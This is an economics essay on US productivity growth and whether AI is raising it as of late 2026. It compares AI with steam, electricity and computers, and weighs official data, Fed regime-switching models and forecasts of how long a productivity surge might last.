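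He then compared the missing output with estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most were less than 5 percent of the missing $2.7 trillion. The largest builds on work by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who estimated that internet access could be worth as much as 3 percent of the combined value of a person's income and leisure time. Syverson counted 10.8 hours a day as leisure and valued each hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. For the people who had gained broadband since 2004, this came to about $840 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

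The third test concerned the industries that make digital products and services. Their price-adjusted output rose 64 percent between 2004 and 2015, but it would have risen almost fivefold if it had included all the missing output.

His last test compared national output measured by spending with national output measured by income. If firms were paying people to make products that they then gave away, total income should exceed total spending. After 2004 it did, by about 0.4 percent of output on average. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the surge, and it came from unusually high profits, while wages fell as a share of income.

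Syverson does not consider any one of these tests decisive, and they count most strongly against the idea that measurement error explains the whole slowdown. On his most generous estimate, unmeasured gains could still equal almost a third of it. But most of that estimate is the value of people's free time, which labour productivity is not meant to measure.

### Were the gains only delayed?

Electricity took about forty years to raise American productivity growth, and firms had used computers for decades before growth picked up in 1995. Smartphones and cloud computing may have been going through a similar delay. The MIT Sloan article, published before generative AI existed, argued that slow growth "says nothing about future productivity growth", because earlier technologies also raised productivity only after years of redesigning factories, building roads and retraining workers.

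*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this idea. A firm that reorganises looks less productive at first than it is, like the retailer whose staff stopped serving customers to design a stock-ordering system. Suppose the reorganisation later raises the firm's output from $100 million to $105 million a year with the same staff. The extra $5 million is a return on the earlier investment, just as a new machine would earn a return. But that investment never appeared in the accounts, so statisticians count the whole gain as TFP growth. Measured productivity therefore first dips below true productivity and later catches up quickly, tracing a J.

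Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. Most of this large correction applies to the years before the slowdown. The working-paper version put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so the correction adds only about 4 percent to TFP growth between then and the end of 2017, or about 0.3 points a year. Official TFP growth had fallen by about 1.6 points, and because the correction also raises growth in earlier years, it accounts for less than 0.3 points of that slowdown.

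Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf reached a similar result by adding up estimates of what firms spent on training, branding, design and reorganisation. Counting this spending raised output in both periods, but it also raised the amount of capital firms had to work with, and TFP growth after 2004 came out slightly lower than in the official data.

Hidden investment thus explains little of the slow growth up to 2017. It could still have contributed to later gains, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the pickup in growth after 2017 to software. But almost any disappointing record can be explained as a delay. Fifteen years of slow growth would be consistent with a technology whose gains were still to come, and also with one that had few gains left.

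### Were the new inventions simply weaker?

Robert Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. According to Econlib's (2012) summary, the first brought steam and railways between 1750 and 1830, the second included electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, from 1870 to 1900, and the third, the computer age, began around 1960. In Gordon's view, computers had taken over much routine clerical work by the 1980s, while inventions since 2000 had mostly produced smaller and cleverer devices for entertainment and communication.

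He illustrated this by asking audiences to choose between two bundles of technology, according to a Bush Center review of his argument. They could keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop, an Amazon account and running water with indoor toilets. Or they could keep everything invented since, including the iPhone and Facebook, but give up running water and toilets. Audiences laughed because the first choice was so obvious.

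The example is weak evidence about productivity. It is about what people would miss most at home, and much of the value of a toilet or a free app isn't counted in output per hour. It also compares ten years of inventions with running water, which cities took generations to install. An American in 1892, ten years after Edison began selling electric power, would probably also have given up electric light before running water.

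Gordon's better evidence comes from the firms that used IT. Retailers and wholesalers had gained a great deal from computers, but their TFP fell in 2004–07. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, like Fernald in his earlier work, think firms in many industries had used up the easy gains by then. This explanation fits the data from 2004 to 2017 better than mismeasurement or delay does. It did less well as a forecast, because productivity growth recovered after 2017, though not to its 1995–2004 rates.

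### How a technology can improve while its effect fades

A technology's effect on growth depends on how many new uses each improvement opens up. In 2022 the economist Pablo Azar made this argument about shrinking electronics on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Before 1985, computers were too large to be useful in most products and services. Over the next twenty years they became small enough for almost every industry, and most of the productivity gains from smaller electronics came in that period. After 2005 chips kept shrinking, but industries that already used electronics improved only slightly with each new generation.

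Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's optimistic scenario shows how much productivity growth depends on the firms that use a technology. It raises projected labour productivity growth by about 0.7 points a year above the main projection, partly by assuming that the prices of chips, computers and software fall faster. Greater efficiency among IT makers directly accounts for less than 0.1 points of the increase. Almost 0.3 points come from assuming that the rest of business becomes more inventive in response, and about 0.3 from the extra investment that faster progress in both would encourage. Price data could show that chips were improving, but the assumption that other firms would find new uses for them was a guess, which proved wrong from 2012 to 2017.

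## Artificial intelligence up to late 2026

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The Bureau raised its estimate to 2.4 percent on 8 December, after the government revised its economic growth figures upwards (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

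Productivity is growing faster than it did between 2007 and 2019 but more slowly than in the surge of 1995 to 2004. AI has probably contributed to the recent pickup, but most of the evidence suggests that something else started it.

### Growth since 2019

The yearly rates in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and Byrne, Oliner and Sichel calculated the rate for 1995 to 2004.

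| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.2 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The pandemic distorted productivity figures in the early years. When restaurants and hotels sent their staff home in 2020, the people still at work were mostly in jobs that produce more per hour, so average productivity jumped. It fell back when the others returned. Measuring from the end of 2019 avoids most of this problem. US labour productivity growth averaged 2.2 percent a year from then to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

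That is 0.7 percentage points faster than in 2007–19, a pickup about half as large as the surge of 1995 to 2004, which raised growth by about 1.5 points. The current rate also matches the average since 1947, 2.2 percent. Even so, a lasting change of this size would matter. Chad Syverson calculates in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that ten years of growth at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 would leave output per person 7 percent higher.

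We can learn very little from a single quarter's productivity growth. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau first estimated growth in the next quarter at 2.8 percent, then cut the estimate to 1.8 percent in a later release, quoted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. It raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6 to 4.9 percent in about a month.

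Revisions also change the longer averages. In March 2026 the Bureau found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. This raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, with no change to the output figures. Almost a third of the increase from the 2007–19 average comes from this one revision to hours. Forecasters in the late 1990s and mid-2000s were misled by first estimates that later changed by more than this.

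### How much of the pickup is AI?

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board judged AI's effect on productivity to be small so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found that AI use was growing rapidly among firms and consumers, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. In the labour market, they saw some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to changes that came before generative AI spread.

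The official averages support them on timing. Syverson puts growth in output per hour since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, the same as the average since the end of 2019. Output per hour must therefore have grown by roughly 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. The growth in that period is hard to interpret because of pandemic distortions, but generative AI can't have caused it.

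Syverson also thinks the timing makes it less likely that AI alone started the pickup. AI investment was still small relative to the economy when the pickup began, and Americans had started changing jobs and founding businesses more often as the pandemic eased. Workers moving to better jobs and new firms replacing weaker ones can raise productivity without any new technology. He adds that AI could be contributing by now even if it didn't start the pickup, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts.

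Carollo and colleagues still think growth may rise further as data centres open and firms learn to use AI better. Their case for large and persistent effects rests on AI's resemblance to earlier general-purpose technologies. This resemblance is a reasonable argument for expecting a boost, but a weaker one for predicting how long it will last, since the earlier boosts differed so much.

#### Estimates that credit AI with more

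The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is the most prominent of those who already see AI's effect in the national figures. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible", as Fortune (2026) reported. His evidence was that statisticians had cut their estimate of job growth by about 403,000 while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 percent, which meant that output per worker was rising. He argued that the United States was moving from a phase in which firms invest in reorganising around AI to a "harvest phase".

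The Decoder noted at the time that the data were noisy, the cause was hard to prove, and spending on AI infrastructure might explain the GDP growth. Later figures were less favourable to Brynjolfsson's argument. In March the Bureau estimated that business output had grown at a 2.6 percent rate in the last quarter of 2025, then lowered the estimate to 1.5 percent. Business output is narrower than GDP, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the quarter was clearly weaker than it had looked in February. The lower job count remained after the revisions and is the reason the average since 2019 rose.

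In the same months, however, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark about computers: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

Part of the disagreement is about which AI people mean. Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* includes the view of Daniel Rock, the economist who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson. Rock thinks that the AI now raising productivity is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in the figures. Bontadini and colleagues similarly credited software with half of the rise in growth after 2017. If they are right, AI's contribution is already substantial and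 began about nine years ago. McAfee, Rock and Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the optimistic reading.

#### Comparing sectors

If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this in his Economic Innovation Group essay. For each sector, he subtracted its yearly contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–19 from its yearly contribution in 2019–25. He then compared this change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey.

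Sectors that used more AI saw a larger pickup in productivity growth, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. Retail is a large part of the reason, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice". There is also a good reason to keep retail in, because it is the best evidence in the comparison that something other than AI was raising productivity.

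About half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT, and the survey measured AI use only at the end. Information and finance firms might have adopted AI early because they were already growing and had money to spend on it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for an effect of AI, though a large effect in the sectors that use AI most would probably have been easier to see.

### Building data centres and using AI

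Spending on data centres is already very large. It counts towards GDP immediately and can raise GDP for years, even if AI does not increase how much people produce per hour.

The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. The Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses a forecast that this spending will double to $755 billion in 2026 and reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States. According to Fortune (2026), the strategist Joachim Klement put technology investment at 93 percent of US GDP growth in May 2026, compared with a peak of 56 percent during the technology boom that ended in 2000.

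Figures like Klement's are easy to misread because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million, because statisticians subtract imports. The economist James Hamilton made this point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) about the third quarter of 2026, when AI investment made a big contribution to growth before imports were subtracted and a more modest one afterwards. Some of the builders and engineers would also have worked on other projects without the AI boom.

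Building a data centre adds to American output but also uses American workers' time, so it adds little to output per hour. Furman's estimate that the boom has raised output by about 0.6 percent mostly reflects this kind of extra demand. Once a data centre opens, its servers count as capital, and having more capital per hour worked, known as capital deepening, does raise output per hour. The national figures don't show this effect yet. Capital deepening's contribution to growth fell from about 1.1 percentage points in 2024 to 0.9 in 2025, partly because hours worked grew by 0.4 percent in 2025 after no growth in 2024, which spread the capital over more hours.

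Another reason may be that AI is squeezing out other investment. Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years after adjusting for prices. In parts of the country, businesses can't find construction workers.

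Computer prices are also rising. In the 1990s, IT equipment got about 8.6 percent cheaper each year after adjusting for quality, which is why so many firms bought it. According to Baker, computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades, so a dollar of investment buys less equipment than it did. Better software makes up for some of this. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make AI models about three times more efficient each year, so the cost of getting a given task done by AI can keep falling while chips get more expensive.

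### Why faster programmers may not mean much more software

People using AI for particular tasks often get a lot more done. Brynjolfsson found gains of up to 34 percent among customer service agents, and researchers have found similar improvements in writing, sales, consulting and software development, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Gains like these can shrink before they reach a finished product. Programming is a useful example because firms have adopted AI more aggressively there than in most other kinds of work.

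Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each new version of its program: 36 writing code and 64 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13, and a release takes 77 hours. The team can now release 30 percent more software in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the gain to 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but most office work has a similar mix of steps that AI speeds up and steps that it doesn't.

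The apparent size of AI's effect on the economy therefore depends on which stage of software production one measures. Bontadini and colleagues put software production at about 4 percent of output in some economies. If every software producer in such an economy sped up as much as the team in the example, and every line of code counted as output, national output would be about 7 percent higher. If releases were counted instead, it would be about 1.2 percent higher, or 0.4 percentage points a year if the gain took three years. Official statistics could also miss some of the gain, since statisticians value the software that firms write for their own use largely at its production cost.

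Supervision also takes up some of the time saved. The law firm Wilson Sonsini built an AI tool, trained on the firm's own practices, to review agreements for cloud services. Its chief innovation officer, Annie Datesh, told Marketplace in 2025 that the tool was like a new employee, who slows everyone down at first because someone has to check the work. Checking should take less time as the tools and the staff improve. The other steps will limit the gains until firms speed them up too, much as factories gained little from electric motors while they kept the old line shafts.

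### How fast firms are adopting AI

Generative AI has spread faster than electric motors did. Factories began using motors in about 1883, and sixteen years later motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove factory machines. Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT's release, that about 6 percent of American companies were using generative AI. The Productivity Institute described business use of AI in the third quarter of 2025 as limited but rising, particularly at large firms. Broadband took about eleven years to spread from 12 percent of people to 80 percent of households.

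The Census Bureau's survey shows that AI use differs widely between sectors. It is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants. Steam use was similarly uneven in 1870, when mining and cotton textiles had almost half of all steam power. The sectors that use AI least employ millions of people whose work is mostly physical, and chatbots may never help them much.

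The comparison with motors makes AI adoption look somewhat further along than it is, because the figures for motors measure how much of a factory's machinery ran on electricity, while surveys of AI ask firms whether they use it at all. A bank with 50,000 staff counts as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot, and the version of the Census figures that Syverson uses gives large firms more weight. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is a better guide to how much work has changed.

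Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did, which by his count took about 30 years, because AI needs no special equipment or skills. That is a good reason to expect people to start using it quickly, but a weaker reason to expect firms to redesign their work quickly, and David and others found that this redesign accounted for most of the delay in the electric factory. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Marketplace in 2025 that the effect on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible" and would take a couple of years to reach the official figures.

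### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist who expects little from recent inventions, have a $400 bet on productivity growth, registered on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent. He expects AI to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers did, and he doubts that it can automate enough work to change the national figures much. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps "really are minor" compared with the change from horses to trucks.

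Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth has averaged about 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, so he wins if it averages more than about 1 percent a year from now until the end of 2029. Gordon needs growth to fall well below the 1.5 percent a year of 2007–19. Growth was that slow between 2012 and 2017, at only about 0.8 percent a year, and a recession late in the decade could also slow it enough. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters together gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning.

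Winning the bet would not settle their argument about AI. The terms don't mention what causes the growth, so growth from changes in jobs and new businesses after the pandemic counts in Brynjolfsson's favour as much as growth from software. The threshold of 1.8 percent is also below the average since 1947. Productivity growth could exceed it for the whole decade and still be much slower than when firms were learning to use computers.

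## How long the boosts lasted, and how much a handful of cases can show

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity growth, and each boost eventually ended. The table compares the three. Size is how much each technology added to annual labour productivity growth at its peak, counting both investment in the technology and the TFP gains that researchers credit to it.

| | Steam in Britain | Electricity in the United States | Computers in the United States |
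|---|---|---|---|
| First practical use | 1769 (Watt's patent) | About 1883 (first factory motors) | About 1960 |
| Start of the surge | About 1830 | 1919 | 1995–97 |
| Length | About 40 years | 10 years in factories, over 50 if the whole fast period counts | 6.5 to 10.5 years |
| Contribution at the peak (points a year) | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.5 |
| National growth before and after the end (percent a year) | Output per hour: 2.1, then 1.1 | TFP: 2.2, then 0.5 (after 1973) | Output per hour: 3.1, then 1.6 |
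| Link between surge and technology | Well measured, but steam explains little of the growth | Disputed, with estimates of factory spillovers differing fourfold | Strong for 1995–2000, weaker afterwards |

The low end of the range for electricity combines Crafts's investment figures with Bakker and colleagues' lower estimate of the TFP gains. Broadband and smartphones have no column because no surge followed them.

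By these dates the delay was about 61 years for steam, 36 for electricity and 35 for computers, but it depends on the starting date chosen. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) starts from the laboratory discoveries of the 1830s and gets nearly 100 years for electricity. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) dates the IT revolution from the 1970s, which shortens the delay for computers to a little over 20 years.

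Growth slowed after each boost, but only computers give a clear example of a level effect. American output per hour grew by 1.56 percent a year both before and after the computer surge. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, finds an even larger slowdown of 1.9 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2004–15. In Britain, growth halved after 1873, but steam's fading contribution explains only about a tenth of the drop. The American slowdown of 1973 came more than forty years after most factories had switched to electric motors.

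The lengths of the boosts vary far more than the delays do. If electricity's boost lasted ten years, bigger boosts appear to be shorter, as we would expect from the arithmetic of fast adoption. But with only three cases, this pattern would appear by chance one time in six even if size and length were unrelated, and it disappears if electricity's boost lasted fifty years.

### Estimating the state of the economy

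Regime-switching models can be used to estimate how long boosts last without data on technology. In these models, growth alternates between a high and a low state, with a small, fixed chance each quarter of moving to the other state. The analyst estimates that chance and the two average growth rates from past data, then calculates how probable each state was in each quarter.

Foerster and colleagues applied such a model to TFP in American business from 1947 to 2019. They found that TFP grows by about 2.0 percent a year in the high state and 0.6 percent in the low state. A state lasts about 60 quarters, or 15 years, on average, so the chance of leaving it in any one quarter is about 1 in 60.

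One quarter's growth figure is weak evidence of whether productivity is in the high or the low state. Output per hour grows by about 2.9 percent a year in the high state and 1.3 percent in the low one, but quarterly rates have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. If those rates follow a bell curve, growth of 5 percent is about 1.3 times as probable in the high state as in the low one, so seeing it would raise the chance of the high state from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If growth instead ran steadily at 2.9 percent, it would take about seven years to raise the chance from 50 to 90 percent. In practice the wait is probably shorter, because an unusually strong quarter tends to be partly offset by the next.

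In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), James Kahn and Robert Rich tried to detect changes in productivity growth sooner by adding data on pay and consumption. In standard growth theory, pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked follow the same long-run trend as output per hour, so a lasting change should appear in all three. Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone could not decisively show that growth had picked up in the 1990s, but the evidence became strong when they included pay and consumption. They calculated that their model would have detected the change within one quarter after it happened, but that test used revised data, which nobody had at the time.

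### How the models performed

Foerster and colleagues made two growth forecasts for 2025. The lower, 0.6 percent, assumed that the slow-growth state would continue. The higher, 1.1 percent, combined slow and fast growth. With a 1 in 60 chance of switching between the two states each quarter, the probability of slow growth falls towards 50 percent, from 75 percent at the end of 2019 to about 62 percent by the middle of 2025. Foerster and colleagues reported about 60 percent.

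The official figure for 2025 was 0.8 percent, between the two forecasts. The comparison is rough because the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures TFP somewhat differently from the series that Foerster and colleagues used. It is also a weak test because TFP growth varies so much from year to year. According to the official data on FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page, TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, and grew by 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent in the next three years. The five-year average is 1.3 percent, halfway between the two states. Without 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic, the average is 0.7 percent, close to the low state.

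Kahn and Rich's model faced a harder test in the mid-2000s, when productivity growth slowed. It gave some warning from the third quarter of 2005, because pay was rising slowly, but the warning faded after statisticians revised pay growth upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich reported in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that the underlying trend was still strong. They later estimated that the slowdown had begun in 2004.

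The model did not put a high probability on the low state until sometime between June and August 2007. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) attributes the change mainly to a data revision that lowered estimated growth over the previous three years. The probability fell after early figures for 2009 showed output per hour growing by more than 6 percent, and by June 2011 it was only about 40 percent. Another downward revision that August raised it to 90 percent.

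It therefore took about three years to detect the slowdown and seven to become confident of it. In the Cleveland Fed article, Kahn, Rich and a colleague report a better record for the model, which they say picked up the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. Much of the difference arises because their newer estimates date the start of the slowdown to early 2005. The method has also produced false alarms. The probability of fast growth rose during several recoveries after 1973, but the faster growth didn't last.

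### Which state the United States is in now

The newest estimate comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026), which updates the model that Foerster and colleagues used. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated chance that the economy is in the high-growth state is about 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP.

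The gap between the two figures probably reflects capital deepening, since firms have invested heavily in AI equipment and software. Output per hour in business grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to the middle of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). That is about midway between the rates for 2005–22 (1.5 percent) and 1996–2004 (3.3 percent), so a probability near one half is unsurprising.

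Since then the TFP figures have weakened. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, shows that TFP, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, fell by 0.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Unadjusted TFP grew by 1.1 percent. Adding these quarters would probably lower the 21 percent, though output per hour grew quickly in the third quarter.

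Analysts disagree about how strong recent US productivity growth is. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, argues that almost no growth is left after adjusting for harder work. The Productivity Institute calls the early 2026 trend in labour productivity the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. Luck's measure is more useful to forecasters, because firms can't raise productivity indefinitely by working people harder. But a surge in total factor productivity (TFP) could still follow the investment, as it did after 2000 among firms that used computers.

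The San Francisco Fed's researchers also ran their model on data that stopped in 1997, when the computer surge was under way. Both probabilities were rising, with the stronger signal coming from labour productivity, but neither was conclusive. The researchers see the resemblance to today as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a weak one, because the false alarms after 1973 also began with a rising probability.

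Revisions to past data can change the estimates as much as new events do. In August 2024, Kahn and Rich's model still placed the economy in the low-growth state. By November, it put the probability of the high-growth state at 41 percent, mostly because the government had revised its figures going back to 2018. The revision raised growth in output per hour by 0.21 percentage points a year, and growth in pay and consumption per hour by more.

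### The chance that a surge continues

If a state's chance of ending never changes, the probability that it lasts another *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is the average length in years. With Foerster and colleagues' average of 15 years, a surge has a 72 percent chance of lasting five more years, 51 percent of lasting ten and 26 percent of lasting twenty.

These figures assume that the economy is already in the high state. If the chance of that is 57 percent, the chance that the United States is in a surge that will last at least ten more years falls to about 29 percent. If the chance of being in the high state is 21 percent, it falls to about 11 percent.

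Over ten years, though, the current state matters little to the model's forecast, because the economy can switch states in the meantime. If both states last 15 years on average, a 57 percent chance of being in the high state today becomes a 52 percent chance ten years from now, and a 21 percent chance becomes 43 percent. Expected TFP growth is then 1.3 percent a year in the first case and 1.2 percent in the second. The model also assumes that average growth never exceeds the high state's 2.0 percent, so it assigns no probability to an acceleration beyond what happened between 1947 and 2019.

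The assumption that a surge is equally likely to end in any year is doubtful. It implies that a surge that has already run for ten years will last, on average, as many more years as one that has just begun. If a boost comes from the spread of one technology, it should become more likely to end as the last firms adopt it. But if each invention leads to others, a long surge might be a sign that more inventions are coming. Testing these ideas would require data on many surges that have ended.

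### What two endings can show

Since 1947 the United States has had two finished periods of fast growth, 1947–73 and 1995–2004. They lasted 26 and 9 years, an average of 17.5. That average is a poor guide because it rests on only two cases.

The record is reasonably consistent with an average surge length of about 5 to 145 years, which is the 95 percent range. If the average were 5 years, 35 years of fast growth should have contained about seven endings, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be less than 3 percent. If the average were 145 years, the chance of seeing two or more endings in 35 years would also be less than 3 percent.

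The answer also depends on when the first period began. The official quarterly series starts in 1947, but TFP growth had been fast since about 1920. Counting from 1920 gives two endings in 62 years, or an average of 31 years, with a range from about 9 to about 256. The disagreement over when the computer surge began and ended matters much less, because it changes the 35-year total by only two or three years.

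Estimates of how long surges last can change a lot when one more surge ends. In 2003, Kahn and Rich used data up to 2002, before the computer surge had ended, and estimated that the high-growth state lasted 25 years on average and the low-growth state 17.9. The table shows what each estimate implies for a surge that is already under way.

| Basis for the average length | Average (years) | Chance of 5 more years | Chance of 10 more | Chance of 20 more |
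|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, either state | 15 | 72% | 51% | 26% |
| Kahn and Rich, 2003, high state | 25 | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| Two surges, counted from 1947 | 17.5 | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| Two surges, counted from 1920 | 31 | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| Bottom of the range from 1947 | 5 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Top of the range from 1947 | 145 | 97% | 93% | 87% |

In the first four rows, the estimated chance of ten more years ranges from about half to three-quarters. All four estimates rely on the same two or three turning points, so their agreement is misleading, as the last two rows show. A forecaster could defend almost any probability between 14 and 93 percent without contradicting the record.

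### Which technologies and surges get counted

Economists choose the technologies for comparisons like these after seeing how they turned out. Nobody can be sure in an invention's early years that it will become a general-purpose technology. Suppose ten inventions once looked as promising as electricity did in 1890, and three of them later raised national growth. A table of only those three would show a surge every time, although the right forecast at the start would have been a 30 percent chance for each invention.

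The internet can reasonably be counted as a technology in its own right or as a late stage of computing. Under the first grouping, it is the only one of four technologies that had no productivity surge. Under the second, there are three technologies and all of them had a surge, so a disappointing case easily drops out and the record looks better for new technologies.

Short surges are also easy to miss, because two or three good years look much like random variation. The surges that economists recognise are therefore mostly the ones that lasted. The Cleveland Fed describes the mid-1980s and early 1990s as ambiguous in its account of the postwar record. Its model also shows a brief burst around the pandemic, which the bank attributes to unprecedented swings in employment. If some of these were real surges that faded quickly, the true average length is shorter than the usual estimates.

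A table of finished boosts has the opposite bias, because it leaves out any boost that hasn't ended. If Crafts is right that the Industrial Revolution's new method of invention permanently raised growth, the table omits the most important boost of the last 250 years. Including it would make lasting boosts look more likely, though the evidence for his view is thin.

### Other causes, and one country

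A technology's effect may continue after a period of fast growth ends. Daly notes that other researchers also credited the strong American economy of the 1990s to deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices. Changes in the workforce may have helped the surge of the 1920s, and the oil shock may have helped to end the fast growth before 1973. If causes like these helped to start or stop a surge, its length depends partly on them, and a forecaster can't simply assume that a new technology's surge will last as long.

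The same difficulty applies to recent data. The Cleveland Fed points out that some of the strong productivity growth since 2023 may have been a one-time gain from supply chains recovering after the pandemic. That gain would still raise a regime-switching model's estimate of the probability that the economy is in the high-growth state.

Some economists doubt that productivity growth switches between a high and a low state. In *Predicting medium-term TFP growth in the United States*, Crafts and Mills used a model that allowed the trend in American TFP growth to change gradually, and found that it had declined steadily from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year. On that reading, the computer surge was a temporary departure from a slow decline, and it makes little sense to ask how long a high state lasts.

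The economist Thomas Philippon proposed another reason for growth to decline, which is that economies add to their useful knowledge instead of multiplying it. Jenner and Wheeler (2023) explain his idea in *Trends in productivity*, a paper for the New South Wales Treasury. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by 2 every year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. If Philippon is right, part of the slowdown after each American surge would have happened anyway, and comparing growth before and after a surge exaggerates how much of the boost was lost.

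These explanations are hard to separate using one country's history, and the table's record after 1900 is entirely American. The United States is unusual. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, report that its productivity has grown faster than that of many similar countries. They attribute this to strong research and an economy in which new firms and methods spread easily. Electricity produced no uniform surge in Britain, France, Germany or Japan, so a boost measured in the United States may be larger or better timed than one from the same technology elsewhere.

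Adding more countries helps less than it seems to. Productivity growth slowed in almost every rich country after 2004, and in many of them in the 1970s. If these countries slowed for shared reasons, such as an oil shock or the exhaustion of the same technologies, together they provide only about two independent cases of a boost ending.

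## Reasons an AI boost could last longer or end sooner

Earlier productivity boosts faded as adoption neared its limit, firms used up the easiest gains, and new ideas became harder to find. All of these could also end a boost from AI. But unlike electric motors, AI can do some of the research itself, so it might supply the new ideas that keep growth going. How long it could do so depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the work AI can't do holds back the rest.

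### Adoption and the easiest uses

Survey estimates of how far AI has already spread vary widely. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey of firms of all sizes, which found that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey got 88 percent in November 2025 from a sample with many large corporations. Half of American workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it every day.

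These figures imply very different dates for the end of the boost. Suppose AI use follows an S-curve, takes ten years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, and adds most to growth at about the halfway point. Going by the Census figure for firms, the boost would peak in late 2029 and mostly be over by late 2034. Going by the share of workers who have ever used AI, it would have peaked at the end of 2025. Going by daily use, probably the best of these measures, it would peak in early 2030. Regulation, skill shortages and high costs could slow adoption, which would make the boost smaller but longer.

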